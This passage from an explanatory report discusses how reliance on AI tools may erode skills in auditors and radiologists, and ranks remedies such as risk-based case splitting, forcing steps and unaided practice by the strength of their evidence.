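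The training is similarly limited, because it mainly teaches auditors to use the technology, which may not help them judge a loan without it. One partner thought the skills that juniors need for repetitive tasks could become obsolete without harm. But the same partner thought auditors need experience of manual work, and that if the firm gives AI the tasks that involve a lot of judgement, "auditors would lose experience".

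Seethamraju and Hecimovic acknowledge that these accounts may be optimistic and call for evidence from more people, including the firms' clients. They didn't test anyone's skill or observe how auditors used the tools. Only one of the 14 interviewees was an auditor below the rank of manager, although juniors have the most to lose. Senior auditors whom Axelsen interviewed earlier, in 2014, were less reassuring. They thought the juniors moving up through their firms knew less than juniors used to.

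### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they help, with the strongest first.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Today's decision | Later skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cases by risk | Randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women | At least as good, with much less work | Not measured |
| Deciding first and other forcing steps | Randomised experiments with mixed results | Less wrong advice accepted, but no overall gain | Plausible, not measured |
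| Expert screen layout | One course with 67 people, not randomised | Not measured | Small gain, possibly from memory of the layout |
| Simulated cases | Preliminary results from training sessions | Not the aim | Better grasp of the key facts, short of expertise |
| Regular work without the system | Comparisons between firms | Costs time | Plausible, no trial |
| Optional use, narrow tools and training | Firms' own accounts | Not measured | Not measured |

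Ordinary explanations are hard to place in this ranking. Results from several experiments give little reason to expect them to improve decisions unless they make an answer easy to check.

The evidence is much stronger for remedies that protect workers' immediate decisions than for those meant to protect their skill, partly because skill takes longer to study. This gap matters to any firm legally required to provide competent overseers, because it will still need them in ten years.

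A firm could combine the two kinds of remedy and use the time saved by one for the other. If dividing the cases cuts 100 hours of reading to 56, as it did in Sweden, a hospital could have radiologists spend ten of the 44 saved hours reading images without AI. It would still save 34 hours, and it could use the results to check whether the radiologists' unaided reading was getting worse.
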